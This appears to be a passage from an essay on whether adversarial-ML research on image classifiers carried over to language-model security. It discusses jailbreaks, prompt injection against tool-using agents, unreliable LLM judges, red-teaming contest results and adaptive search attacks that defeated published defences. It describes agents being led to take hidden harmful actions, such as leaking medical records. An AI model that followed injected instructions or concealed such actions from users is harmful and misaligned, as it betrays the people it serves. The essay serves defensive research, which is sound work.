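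This makes language models a test of both positions. If norm-bounded work was a detour, little of it should be useful for language models, and attackers with realistic freedom should find weaknesses they would have missed under the old rules. If a field needs clean rules, researchers on language models should find it harder to tell good defences from bad ones or compare results from year to year. Both predictions could be right, because the first is mostly about finding weaknesses and the second is about measuring them.

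### Why text has no epsilon

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model processes for someone else. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models with tools for sending messages, running programs or changing files.

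Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The version of their position paper published at the ICML conference in 2026 is called *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

They explain the missing size limit by what counts as a failure. An image classifier's right answer depends on the picture, so the rules had to keep the picture close to the original. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because the model should not give instructions for a bomb whatever the user writes. Almost any text is therefore a legitimate attack, except in trivial cases such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed. There is no agreed rule for excluding these cases.

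Attacks on text are also harder to compute. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255, but can't move a word slightly towards another word. No formula measures whether an answer is harmful either, so attack programs usually maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that a useful check for attacks on image classifiers doesn't work for language models. An attack with no size limit should reduce any image classifier to 0% accuracy, so if it doesn't, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no limit and no defence, so a low success rate may mean that the model is robust or only that the search was poor.

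Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking because the attacker usually wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the agent did it. But the attacker has just as much freedom as in jailbreaking, and Rando and colleagues note that a realistic test also requires a simulated working environment, which takes a lot of work to build.

### Who decides whether a jailbreak worked?

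Early studies searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Most now use a second language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. If a defence filters answers in much the same way as the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score by blocking only what the judge would have flagged.

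The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example from an earlier paper. Under a judge with fixed rules, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that the judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the unusual answers that attacks produce. Judging errors may therefore account for some reported improvements in attacks, including those of Best-of-N, which tries many variations of a request. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, an attacker whose 100 independent attempts all produce harmless answers still has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

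Norm-bounded tests have labelling errors too, as Bartoldson and colleagues found at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. But two groups that run the same classifier on the same altered images will agree on which ones it got wrong. The prediction that the newer field would measure progress worse is clearly right on this point.

### What the contests measured

Some contests reduced this problem by giving attackers a goal that is easy to check. In HackAPrompt, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), entrants tried to make a model ignore its assigned task and produce a particular output, such as a key phrase.

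The SaTML conference held a capture-the-flag contest in 2024, with separate phases for defence and attack. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), 39 teams submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 of them after checking that the defended models were still useful, since a team could otherwise make a model safe by having it refuse everything.

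The largest contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated situations in which entrants tried to make an agent break its own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models whose names the entrants couldn't see. AI judges scored the attempts, government experts heard appeals, and the prizes totaled $171,800.

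*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week successor competition with 13 models and 41 situations. Entrants controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a harmful action that its final answer to the user did not reveal. In most situations, a program checked the action and a language model judged whether the answer concealed it.

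| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | – |
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 teams | 137,063 chats | 35 teams broke at least one defence |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan, published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 successes |

These contests exposed weaknesses that a norm-bounded test could not have. In the 2025 contest, entrants succeeded 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in outside material, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. Someone who emails an agent writes the whole email, so a test that allowed only small changes to an existing email would miss most of the danger. This supports the view that norm-bounded work was a detour, at least for finding weaknesses.

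It was much harder to measure how vulnerable the models were, because an attacker's chance of success ranged from a few percent to nearly 100%, depending on the metric. In the 2025 contest, about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. Gray Swan gives rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. The paper's breakdown by type of attack gives an overall rate of 12.7%, which must have been counted differently. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them. With ten tries, these attacks made most models break the rules in nearly every situation.

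Weak attacks dilute the lowest of these figures, as they diluted the score in the NIPS 2017 contest. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including those of beginners and trial runs that entrants never submitted for judging. By this measure, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They also report how many situations had at least one success, which is closer to a worst-case measure. Entrants broke Opus in 13 of 37 situations and Gemini in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so a longer contest would probably have found more.

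Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates are averages over entrants of mixed ability, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

They later replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Opus was still the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest. Attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. The broad differences between models were therefore more consistent than their exact order. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had originally fooled, whereas an altered image fools the same deterministic classifier every time.

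Comparing the two Gray Swan contests reveals almost nothing about progress, because the models, the situations and the definition of success all changed between them. The share of successful attempts was 3.4% in the first and 3.2% in the second. The organisers plan regular new rounds with new situations, because models soon become resistant to published attacks. New situations keep the test relevant but make it hard to build a long record like CIFAR-10's. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

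The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a large red-teaming competition for AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests because real attackers keep adapting, unlike a fixed list of attacks. But the organisers made the competition somewhat less realistic by switching off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage.

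### People against programs

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

One of the attack programs used a language model to write the attacks. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, and the program gave the most promising ones back to the first model to improve. The table shows results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

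| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

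PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Adversarial training had also reduced image classifiers' accuracy on clean images, though usually by much less.

Greater realism doesn't explain the jump from 0% to 71% or 89%, because the fixed and search attacks had the same kinds of goals in the same simulated environment. The rates rose because the attacker tried harder and responded to the defence. The result supports the old lesson about adaptive attacks more than it supports realistic rules. Knowing about a defence can also help the attacker. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with a full description of it.

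Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person beat each combination of task, model and defence in the contest. The search program attacked 29 of these combinations and succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each.

The crowd clearly beat the program, but the comparison is not quite fair because up to several hundred people attacked each system and a single success was enough, whereas the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it did.

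The contest's success rates are also a poor guide to how well the defences work. Entrants succeeded in 9.3% of their attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and in 23.8% when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. A filter is very unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably comes from who attacked each version and how much they had already learned.

Experience with images did mislead researchers about how to attack language models. With images, a simple gradient program had found errors far more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers then treated language models as the same kind of problem, and built automated attacks that were slow, expensive and often worse than expert humans. Their own paper used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences it tested, and they generally advise against such attacks for text.

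### What carried over

The most useful rule to carry over was that an attacker must be able to adapt to the defence. But many researchers tested their language model defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

It is hard to say how much credit norm-bounded research deserves for the rule. The rule follows from cryptography's much older principle of not relying on secrecy, so researchers could have learned it without image classifiers. The image work added many cases of defences failing under exact rules, and it gave people such as Carlini and Tramèr experience in breaking them.

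In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues thought such a series unlikely for language models, because attacks were too slow and expensive for many researchers to test other people's defences. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences. But much of their team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the worry may still hold for researchers with fewer resources.

Research on image classifiers had also shown that training on a fixed set of attacks did not make them robust, while computing fresh attacks at every step of training did. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in three language model defences trained on fixed sets of attacks. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time.

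Applying adversarial training directly to language models, however, takes far more computation. On images, it needs only a few gradient steps per image. A well-known gradient attack on text takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Repeating that for every training example would be impractical.

Some researchers avoid the search by altering the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms these lists from layer to layer. If h is the numbers at some layer, researchers can run ordinary adversarial training with h + δ in place of the altered picture and a loss that is high when the model behaves badly. Unlike words, the numbers in h can change by any small amount, so the gradient methods work again. The size of δ must be limited to ε because an attacker who could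 change h without limit could replace all the text the model had processed.

This is even less realistic as a description of an attacker than the original norm bound, because a user can only type words and most values of h + δ don't correspond to any text. Schwinn and colleagues therefore regard attacks on internal representations as mainly a development tool. Rando and colleagues include this kind of training among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can yet quantify. None of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* relied on it, so that study doesn't settle how well it works. Its proponents hope, much as Goodfellow did in 2014, that robustness to small numerical changes will also protect against other attacks.

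Small-perturbation attacks also apply more directly to models that accept images, because the old gradient methods work on pixels. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* mentions image pixels as one place to hide instructions for an agent. But an attacker who publishes a web page or an advertisement usually controls the whole image and doesn't need to keep the change small. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported included agents that work from screenshots, but entrants supplied text for the agents to read, so it didn't test how well invisible pixel changes work.

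### Should language models have a toy problem?

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field looks worse only because it has finally taken on real security problems. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for text, such as one that allows only a fixed-length addition before a request or a limited number of changes to a sentence. On this view, they were right to study attackers without such limits instead.

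They answer that there are two good reasons to study attacks, and that each paper should state which one applies. To expose a real danger, researchers only need to show that an attack works, even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend small formal problems like the norm-bounded one. They also think a field that can't solve a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving the general one.

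Schwinn and colleagues propose some problems of this kind. One is to stop a model from using slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a key only after a hidden input, and then test whether attack programs can extract it. The designer knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to find one must be too weak. This would restore the kind of check that researchers lost when they moved from images to text.

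They also set out the case against their proposal. Simplified tests could draw attention away from real systems, which combine a model with filters and monitoring. Image classifiers that resisted small changes to an image had still failed when the colour or weather changed. People found very simple rewordings of harmful requests that could get past the safeguards of most leading language models, and automated attacks had missed them. Fast progress in models could also make a narrow solution obsolete before anyone used it.

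The agent contests suggest that researchers can combine exact scoring with a realistic attacker. A program can check whether an agent sent the email or deleted the file, however the attacker phrased the instruction. This check does part of what the norm did for images by settling which attacks succeeded, but it doesn't make the strongest attack easier to find. Without a strong standard attack, a low attack score is still weak evidence of safety.

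Work on that second problem can use artificial targets. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attack programs that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, both at getting models to answer harmful requests and at making them produce a fixed string of random tokens. Attackers have no use for the random string, but it is easy to check whether a model produced it.
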